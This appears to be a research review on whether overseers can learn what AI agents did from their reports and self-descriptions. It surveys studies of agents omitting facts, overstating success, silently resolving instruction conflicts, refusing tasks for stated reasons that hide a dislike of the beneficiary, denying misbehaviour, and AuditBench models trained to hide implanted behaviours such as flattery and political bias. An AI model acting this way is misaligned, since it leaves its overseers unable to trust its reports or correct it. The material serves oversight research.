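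Length again explains much of the result. A reader who listed only four of a session's 59 actions, all correctly, would score 8/63, or about 13%, close to the median score of 14%. The instructions also barred the model from adding actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them, so it could not raise its score by guessing that the agent had read some files first.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions about the work. Their agents, all running the model HY4-preview, tried to fix 37 reported problems in Python projects, each with hidden tests that checked the fix. The user gave the same four instructions each time: investigate without changing any code, fix the problem, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each instruction, a model extracted facts from the record of the work, kept those it rated reasonably important,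 and wrote questions about them with reference answers. Readers with access to different parts of the record then answered the same questions, and a model graded their answers, giving half credit for partly correct ones.

Xu and colleagues dropped 56 of the 4,855 questions, either because a reader with the full record never got any credit or because the task description gave away the answer. The results for the other 4,799 were:

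| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| The user's instructions and all reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| The full terminal record | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full context without the written reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

Copies of the agents scored 93.6% when questioned at the same points. The terminal record is what the user could see by scrolling back through the agent's window, where the software shortens or hides long outputs. Reading all of it recovers about half of what a reader of the reports misses. However, few supervisors are likely to read 25,000 characters after every job, and the experiment used only language models as readers.

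People can miss problems even when they can check the work themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which participants reviewed an agent's output containing defects nobody had pointed out. They could reread the task, run the program and edit the code, but they resolved the defect in 26 of 71 cases.

Agents' reports appear to omit information that would matter to a supervisor, not just trivia such as the exact name of a temporary file. Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether a sample of the questions would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full context scored 91.4%, so the gap was still 36 percentage points. On 74 questions that two models agreed did not depend on exact wording, the gap was 37 points. No person checked which questions were relevant, which is a real weakness.

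Another worry is that one model, HY4-preview, did the work, wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the grading. A model from a different developer, DeepSeek, repeated every stage of the measurement on the same 37 sessions, beginning with the choice of facts. It found a gap of 39.8 points, compared with 40.7 originally. In a separate check on 12 tasks, a DeepSeek model did the coding and HY4-preview measured the gap. It was 52.7 points, compared with 52.2 when HY4-preview did the coding on the same tasks.

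The 37 tasks were not a random selection and included fewer of the hardest problems than the full set of 76. The gap on the other 39 was 46.2 points. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, and Xu and colleagues can't say what caused it because they ran those tasks later and with a newer version of the prompts.

### After a successful repair

The hidden tests confirmed that the agents had fixed 30 of the 37 problems by the end. For those 30, a reader of all the reports answered 57.1% of the final questions correctly, and a reader of the full context answered 91.9%. This gap of 34.8 points is somewhat smaller than the overall one, but the reader of the full context scored higher in 28 of the 30 tasks. A supervisor who knows that the tests pass can therefore still not know a lot about how the agent fixed the problem and what could go wrong next.

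In the Django session, the gap included the reason a risk was wider than the agent first thought. The agent had already found that some websites could crash after their owner changed the site's secret key. It then worked out that changing a password could also cause the server error described earlier, because Django would call a function that some websites' own user accounts might lack when a stored login no longer matched. Both readers were asked three times why the risk was wider. The reader with only the reports gave one wrong answer and twice could not answer, while the reader with the full context was right all three times.

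The gap of 34.8 points, like the Django example, concerns answers to an open question rather than purely volunteered reports, because the user had just asked about remaining risk. Across all 37 tasks, the gap was 42 to 45 points after each of the first three instructions and 34.5 after the request to assess risk. The request may have narrowed the gap, but the questions also changed from one stage to the next.

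Other omissions seem less serious. In a session on pytest, a tool for running tests, an agent backed up its changes and removed them from the project to see how the original code behaved. The next command crashed before any test ran. The agent then restored its changes and tried again successfully. Its reports gave the final results but did not mention the failed attempt. Many supervisors would not mind this omission, but someone deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised might want to know that it had briefly removed its own repair.

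### Mentioned without enough detail

Two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover fully, and judged whether the report mentioned each fact and whether it contained enough information to answer the question. Xu and colleagues weighted the results to represent all the lost facts:

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned, but with too little detail | 55.4% | 59.2% |
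| Not mentioned | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Enough detail, but the reader still missed it | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Uncertain | 0% | 3.4% |

Insufficient detail was the largest category for both annotators, but the margins of error are too wide to say that it accounts for more than half of the loss. An omission rate does not count this kind of loss, and would not count it for the two Django test scripts described earlier.

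If insufficient detail is the problem, adding more mentions shouldn't help much. Xu and colleagues tested this on 99 facts that the reports mentioned too briefly. Adding another related mention made no detectable difference to readers' scores. Adding evidence from the record produced scores 19 points higher than adding a mention did. However, the model selecting the evidence could see the reference answer. The gain was 59 points where the added text closely resembled that answer and 14 points elsewhere. The 14-point gain is probably a better guide to how much more detail would improve an ordinary report.

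### Can better reports close the gap?

In the rewriting experiment mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues compared the original reports with two kinds of rewrite. Readers of the originals scored 67.2%. Ordinary rewrites raised the score by 8.3 points. Rewrites that focused on the kinds of information reports usually lost, such as failures and the state of the computer, raised it by 8.5 points, which was too close to tell the two methods apart. The experiment used a different subset of questions and a different average from the main results, so only the differences in score are comparable.

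The gain doesn't show that the agents could have written the better versions themselves, because the rewriting model could see the whole record at once. An agent writes its reports as it works and can't revise earlier ones.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues left the original reports alone and added a summary. They measured how many missing facts readers could now recover, counting only facts that could not be inferred from the original reports:

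| Added summary | Typical length in characters | Missing facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary summary of progress | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Summary in a fixed format | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Summary aimed at commonly lost information, kept short | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| The same, without the length limit | 5,694 | 60.2% |

Asking for a summary barely helped. Telling the model which types of information reports tend to leave out helped even when the length limit stayed the same, and helped far more when the summary could be longer. Xu and colleagues chose those types from a separate set of tasks, so the model wasn't being given the answers to this test. But it was told what kinds of facts this agent's reports usually omitted, which a supervisor using a new agent wouldn't know.

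It is less clear whether recovering this information would improve decisions. In a simulation, a model acting as supervisor read the reports and wrote the agent's next instruction. It changed that instruction about 19 percentage points more often when it was given a missing fact than when it was reminded of one it already had. But only one of seven instructions examined by hand explicitly addressed the new fact, and many of the tasks were already solved, so their outcomes had little room to improve.

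### Responses with no text

Some agents give no account of their work because their response is only a tool call. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave models two contradictory instructions with equal authority. For example, a saved note about the user might record that the company always installs its software on one server, while a file of company procedures requires another. The user then asks the agent to start the installation but doesn't specify a server. Pandey recorded which instruction the model followed and whether it told the user about the conflict.

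The test had 52 such situations, and Pandey ran each several times under three conditions on Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which is a frontier model. The model called a tool in 887 of the 1,383 runs, and in 876 of those (98.8%) the response contained no text. A user watching the agent would have seen it go to one of the two servers with no hint that there had been a choice.

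Pandey attributes this silence to the response format, in which the tool call is the whole output and an explanation has no place. That is probably the main reason, but 11 responses did include text along with the tool call, so the format allowed an explanation. Most responses with text also left out the conflict. Of these 506 responses, 354 did not mention it, 70 did, and in the other 82 the model stopped and asked what to do. Over all the runs, 89% gave the user no sign of a conflict. The true share may be slightly lower, because Pandey identified disclosures by looking for certain wording.

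The test also ended after one response. In normal use, an agent would receive the result of its tool call and usually write a closing message, where it could still mention the conflict. The 98.8% figure therefore describes a single step rather than a whole session. It matters most when agents work automatically and nobody asks for a closing message.

An instruction intended to settle such conflicts made silence more likely. Pandey told the models that company procedures should always take precedence over notes about the user. GPT-OSS-20B then stopped to ask in 11 of its 53 responses with text, compared with 31 of 79 without the rule. When the user had forbidden an action that company procedures required, such as deleting accounts, the model went ahead 90% of the time, up from 28%. The model was arguably just doing as it was told, but the user would not have known that someone had overridden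 their prohibition. Pandey wrote all the situations alone and made each contradiction unusually clear, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

### Two ways to sample false claims

False claims need a separate measurement, which is easy to get wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3% of them. They then checked 99 of the harder cases by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human checker accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had only searched the text of the test files.

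They therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3%. The same model had helped match claims to actions, so its leniency probably made the reports look more complete than they were. That would lower the measured omission rate of 90.6%, while the rule of one action per claim raises it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* used two separate samples. The first came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions for problems that developers had visibly objected to. Inaccurate reporting figured in 22.6% of the 16,118 problems they found. The later study took 1,221 of their examples and kept those in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This left 339 claims clear enough to classify, some of which fell into more than one category:

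| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for a lack of sound without having isolated the cause |
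| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that a fix was in a set of changes that had been finalised an hour before the fix existed |

Many of these reports described genuine work. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong place had also passed 225 tests.

This sample can show what false claims look like, but it can't show how common they are, because a case had to contain a false or unsupported claim to be included. Even the relative sizes of the categories are uncertain, since a false claim could be included only if a user noticed it and the agent admitted it.

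Suppose agents make 100 false claims that a feature works and 100 about where information came from. Users notice half of the false claims about features, because the features fail when they try them, but only 5% of those about sources. If the agents admit every mistake that users point out, the sample will contain 50 false claims about features and five about sources, so 91% will be about features even though the two kinds are equally common. Overstated success may dominate the real sample partly for this reason.

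To measure prevalence, the researchers randomly selected 500 sessions, whether or not a user had noticed a problem, and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were unsuitable or that they couldn't resolve, 435 remained. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the earlier conversation and the log, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

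The random sample estimates how often reports contain false or unsupported claims, while the sample of admitted mistakes covers only those that were noticed and admitted. Sorting the claims from the random sample into the same four categories would show how much this selection distorted the first set of percentages.

If the 435 reports were a simple random sample, chance alone would give a range of about 33% to 42%. But the researchers took one report per session, so a report from a session with many others had a smaller chance of selection, and they could use only sessions with adequate records. They present 37.24% as a description of these reports, not an estimate for the whole collection. The rate was lower for individual claims. The researchers tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the detector's published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of them,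 or one in five, were unfaithful.

How often agents wrongly claim success can also vary greatly with the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed tasks in a test of customer-service agents. In two kinds of setting, the agents wrongly claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In a telecoms setting, where the simulated customer also had to carry out some steps, they did so in only 3%.

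Neither sample measures omissions, because both start from claims the agent made. A report that left out the Django error without denying it could pass as faithful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that training that rewards only the absence of false claims would encourage agents to say less. It suggests testing graders with three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. A good grader should prefer the accurate report to the other two.

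### Sessions missing from the collection

The 90.6% omission rate and the 37.24% figure both come from SWE-chat, as do some of the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, so these results share any bias in how SWE-chat was collected. The developers whose sessions it contains work on public projects and chose to install a program that logs their sessions, so they are probably early adopters. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, 83% of the sessions were with Claude Code, so the figures may not apply well to other agents.

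Sessions that went badly may also be missing. The program links each log to code that the developer saved to the project, and a developer who gave up on the agent may have saved nothing. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect their success ratings, which averaged 73.2 out of 100. If missing, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a rating of zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

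Abandoned sessions could raise or lower the 37.24% figure. Some agents in those sessions may have admitted that they had failed, while others may have kept claiming success until the developer gave up.

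## Does asking a model about itself fill the gap?

An agent that still has the record of a job can answer most questions about it. The copies that Xu and colleagues questioned scored 93.6%. An evaluator might instead ask about a disposition, such as how often a model backs down when a user wrongly insists that it has made a mistake. The answer is a rate over thousands of conversations, and the model normally has none of them in its context, so it has to estimate the rate some other way.

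"Did you delete the file?" is about an event, while the similar question "Do you delete files without permission?" is about a disposition. An agent could easily answer the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Evaluators would especially like to trust answers about dispositions, because some behaviour is too rare, slow or dangerous to test directly.

### Checking self-descriptions against behaviour

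Blandfort and Pawar treated a model's description of itself as a prediction and checked it using nine evaluations. These covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, caving in to users, exploiting a scoring system, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, two aspects of airline customer-service work, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model with and without written reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

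The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in a subject such as law. Whenever it gets one right, the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for that subject is the share of correct answers it then abandons. If it got 15 law questions right and abandoned six, its rate for law would be 40%.

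Blandfort and Pawar then described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They did this for each of 23 subjects and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell which subjects have higher rates.

Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. A constant prediction can't distinguish one subject from another, so its correlation was scored as zero. When the model saw the exact questions and predicted its behaviour on each, the correlation rose to 0.20. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, gave 0.37.

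The results over all nine evaluations were similar:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
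| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so the general question was not clearly better than the personal one. The difference between 0.04 and 0.16 depends on wording. When Blandfort and Pawar also removed the word "you" from the description, in a separate check on the smaller models, the two questions did equally badly, at 0.07 and 0.06.

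The 0.53 is not a fair target for self-description, because it comes from real measurements of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar use it to work out how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that sampling noise would allow, the share of reliable variation specific to that model is roughly

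1 − (*r* / *c*)²

This share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore add little. For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 97%, and the other models' behaviour did not help (−0.09). Self-knowledge would have been very useful here, but direct self-report scored only 0.01, rising to 0.11 when the model saw the test items.

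The airline result is less certain than it looks, because there were only seven conditions to rank and the model saw how each task began but not how the long conversation would develop. The evidence is stronger for the five evaluations in which the model saw everything that defined the test.

### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

If a model's answers about itself reflect self-knowledge, they should match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. When the models were given the exact test items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

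In another check, they asked the six smaller models about one another by name. Llama-3.3-70B's answers about which subjects it knew best correlated with its results at 0.07, while the other five models' answers about Llama correlated with those results at 0.29 to 0.50.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from the many descriptions in their training text, and repeat it in the first person when asked about themselves. This explanation fits the results well. It also fits how developers train models, since neither predicting text nor producing answers that people prefer specifically rewards a model for reporting its own rates accurately. But Blandfort and Pawar did not vary the training text, so the source of the picture is still a guess.

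A little of the signal may be specific to the model. Even after adjusting for the other models' behaviour, answers based on the exact items correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Some of that correlation could come from reading the questions more carefully than the other models' average reflects, which would help in predicting any model.

### The self-favouring bias

Asking a model about itself does change the numbers it gives. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were shown the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general, so they weren't just in the habit of giving low numbers.

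A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. In the test of exploiting a scoring system, models' descriptions of themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their descriptions of AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Without that evaluation, the 15-point average would be about 11 points. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points for the question about the model and 27 for the general one. An evaluator who switches to the general question should therefore expect less understatement, but not smaller errors.

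The understatement was worst in the test of misusing tools under pressure, where self-descriptions averaged 42 points too low. Every model gave nearly the same denial for every situation. Such a denial is worthless as evidence, as is the "no" from the agent that gives that answer to every question about deleted files.

More explicit questions could make this worse. In the scoring test, one small Gemini model first predicted that it would choose the wrong answer for extra points 75% of the time. After a full explanation of what the test counted as exploiting the scoring, it predicted 0%. A DeepSeek model's prediction fell from 44% to 8%.

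One possible explanation is that models know their rates but won't admit to them, much as some people interviewed by the Federal Writers' Project kept things from white visitors. To reduce concealment, survey researchers show some people a list of ordinary behaviours and others the same list with a sensitive one added, and ask only how many apply. The difference between the two averages gives the rate for the sensitive item without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the six smaller models in four evaluations, and the resulting estimates had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. That counts against concealment as the main explanation, though they acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate concealment from ignorance.

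### Larger models and training on their own records

Larger models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement with size is still possible. Across the twelve entries, models with more knowledge also tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

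Some of the larger models predicted their own behaviour better when they could reason about the exact items. But their predictions about AI agents in general also improved, and their predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have got better at working out what an AI assistant would do with a given question, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

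Training a model on its own record seems a more direct solution. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models answered "yes" to many kinds of question, then trained each model to state its own rates. They checked what the models had learned on new kinds of question, by looking at how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so knowing how AI assistants behave in general doesn't help much in predicting it.

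The training raised the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's predicted and actual gaps from 0.76 to 0.95 and hardly changed its behaviour. For Qwen2.5-72B the correlation rose from 0.76 to only 0.85, although its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour from before the training. Learning about its behaviour had changed that behaviour, so its description was partly out of date. (The published figures for Llama-3.3-70B show the opposite pattern, which contradicts the paper's description of that model, so two of the figures may be swapped.) Another round of training could correct the description but might also change the behaviour again.

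The models' improvement was also narrow. On demographic bias, Gemma's self-reports went from no correlation with its behavior to a correlation of 0.41, partly because training made Gemma behave more like other models and therefore easier to predict by any method. The models did not consistently get better at predicting their factual knowledge or sycophancy, even though they had learned to describe themselves accurately on the kind of question used in training.

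### A questionnaire for 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar looked at whether a model knows which situations bring out a behaviour in it. A buyer choosing between models might instead ask whether the one that calls itself cautious is more cautious than the rest. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with models from 17 developers.

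Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality tests written for people, which may cover the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The models answered very consistently, and their answers fell into five groups, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

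To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary prompts. People recruited online rated 300 of them for the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

A low correlation could result from unreliable ratings rather than inaccurate self-descriptions. Raters often disagreed about the same response, so Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings randomly in half and checked how well the halves agreed. After a standard correction for using only half the data, reliability ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness, where 1 would be perfect. The highest possible correlation with a measure is roughly the square root of its reliability, so even perfect self-knowledge would have produced a correlation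 of only about 0.55 to 0.78.

That is poor for deference, so a weak result there means little. For guardedness it is good enough to be informative. People could tell cautious models from less cautious ones, and their ratings agreed fairly well with ratings given by language models. But the models' own descriptions had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

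Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, about 70% of the maximum for that trait, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose didn't reliably write more words. If the relationship is real, it probably concerns unrequested additions such as offers of further help.

For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked them against AI judges alone might have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. Perhaps the judges' ratings and the self-descriptions reflect similar ideas of a good assistant, but this was one of many comparisons, and the difference may not replicate.

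Some items in Contreras's questionnaire described a scenario and asked the model to choose what it would do. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same traits. Part of the apparent gap between what models say about themselves and what they do may therefore come from the difference between answering a questionnaire and having a conversation, rather than from poor self-knowledge.

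### Where models do seem to know something

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found better evidence of self-knowledge by asking about a single response. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, without letting it write the answer first. Then they ran the prompt separately and checked the prediction.

Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained other models on the same examples, so those models had the same evidence but no access to the first model's internal workings. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted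 itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% to 36.6%), so the advantage in self-prediction did not come from one model being better at the task.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This difference is hard to explain if GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself.

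The advantage disappeared for longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. It also disappeared for predicting whether the model would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy similar to the tendency Blandfort and Pawar tested. Llama, which was trained to predict itself, predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it for Llama 76.5% of the time.

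Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model can notice a change in its own internal state. Researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. They then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it did and described the thought as about loudness or shouting.

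With the pattern added at the best place and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the standard models the researchers checked gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes were not lucky guesses. The models also reported the injection before it affected their visible text, so they couldn't have worked it out by reading their own output.

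A method that misses four cases in five is not much use on its own to an evaluator, and Anthropic calls the ability "highly unreliable". Even in the successful trials, the researchers could verify only the detection and the concept. The model might have invented everything else it said about the experience. The experiment does show that a model can accurately report an internal state, which a general picture of AI assistants alone could not explain. Anthropic also cites earlier work suggesting that models have some ability to identify tendencies they learned in training, which would be closer to knowing a disposition.

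### Do stated preferences predict conduct?

The UK AI Security Institute obtained some of the highest correlations in this area. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which they preferred out of each possible pair of 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, they checked whether those preferences predicted what the models did:

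| Behaviour | Relationship with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Slightly better for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one and no relationship in two |
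| Success on longer tasks using tools | No detectable relationship |

The very strong result is less surprising than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to use its own preferences. The effect on reading questions was tiny. In one of the two models, accuracy was 89.5% for the most-preferred entities and 88.9% for the least-preferred. The longer tasks involved only ten entities and relatively few runs, so the test could have missed a small effect there.

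The refusals are more troubling, because a user who relied on the model's stated reason wouldn't know that a preference was involved. In some cases, a model refused to answer a reading question, saying that answering would be cheating, but its overall pattern of refusals suggested that it disliked the entity that would benefit.

Other researchers have also found that preferences predict similar choices better than different ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings based on some of a model's choices predicted its other choices between the same kinds of outcome 94.4% of the time, but those preferences did not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with their moves in three games that set private gain against the common good. The answers suggested more concern for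 others and the environment than the moves did.

The measured gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness. They then compared the resulting ranking with the values the models favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

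Mahajan and colleagues left out neutral answers when they ranked the values. In the abstract questions, this removed comparisons where the model had no strong preference and had picked a side only because it had to, so the remaining answers predicted its choices better. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that little was left to rank.

This is another form of selective reporting. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the replies to the abstract questions, depending on the model, so the 0.7 covers only the comparisons on which Llama gave a non-neutral answer. It doesn't show that the model's values in general predict its behaviour. Reminding models of their own rankings before the dilemmas didn't reliably improve the match, and made it worse for the Claude models.

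### What would reconcile these results?

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how closely the question matches the behaviour. Models did best when the two were almost the same, as with preferences and donation advice. After training, they could predict simple features of a single short response. They did badly when they had to estimate a rate over many situations or compare themselves with other models. Similarly, psychologists have found that people's general attitudes predict a particular action less well than their attitudes to that action do.

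Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a rate might be harder for a model to report. While a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response it will give, and training can teach the model to report some of this information. But its rate over hundreds of different situations may not be present in its activity at any one moment. The rate is a consequence of how the model works, just as a person can have a characteristic walk without being able to describe it.

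Their training experiments support this. When they repeated Binder and colleagues' training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its measured dispositions only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models also improved on the first measure but changed little on the second.

The explanation could still be wrong, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest ways to test it. One is to have the model write out its answer to each test item before predicting its rate, which would show whether it can work out its tendencies but doesn't normally do so. Another is to train a simple program to read the rate from the model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the information is there and better questions or training might bring it out, but if it fails, there may be nothing to bring out.

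The preference results need a different check, because Slama and colleagues did not report whether one model's preferences also predict another model's donation advice. If they do, the correlations of 0.94 and above may mostly reflect preferences the models share, and would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Slama and colleagues could test this largely by comparing results they already have.

For tendencies learned in training, the most informative test would implant a behaviour that is unusual for an AI assistant. Researchers could then ask the trained model and the original version about themselves and about AI agents in general. Both versions would give much the same answers if they were relying on a general picture of assistants. If only the trained model described the unusual behaviour, and only when asked about itself, that would be good evidence of self-knowledge.

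Until then, Blandfort and Pawar recommend that evaluators who can't test a model directly rely on the measured behaviour of a similar model, or ask about AI agents in general. Both are reasonable ways to predict what models have in common, but they wouldn't help much with a behaviour that only one model has, such as a particular way of breaking the airline's rules. That model's own answers probably wouldn't reveal it either.

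## Can auditors find behaviour that a model does not admit?

Nobody can count the houses the Monticello survey missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Evaluators usually have the same problem, because they often don't know the truth about a model's natural misbehaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to study implanted behaviours instead. Researchers train a behaviour into a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor fails to find it.

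### AuditBench

To test auditors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models in *AuditBench* by implanting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some flatter every user, some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally, and some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from invented documents that described a model behaving that way. The researchers then trained all four not to admit the behaviour, using a stronger method on one model of each pair. Afterwards, the models still showed the behaviour but rarely admitted it.

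The auditor was an investigator agent, an AI agent that questions and tests another model to find out how it behaves. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it talked to one of the models at length and then made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. The run was a success if another model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers did this 16 times per model for each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

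| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an auditing tool | 30.9% |
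| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, the model writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the opening words of the model's answer. These techniques helped a great deal when another program wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers, but none helped when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

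The investigator rarely found through conversation that the models favoured Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When the models had to write users' messages, they wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four models.

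The scoring was generous, because a run could count as successful with nine wrong guesses out of ten. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which guess to believe, or whether there was anything to find. But much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, and an investigator using one of them would probably do better against the same target models.

The averages also combine very different success rates. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admissions. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested its tools only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well they work on the harder ones.

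### The effect of narrow scenarios

In Petri, one model holds long conversations with another, starting each from a written scenario, and a third model scores the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each of the 56 models. They gave the investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts per model that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

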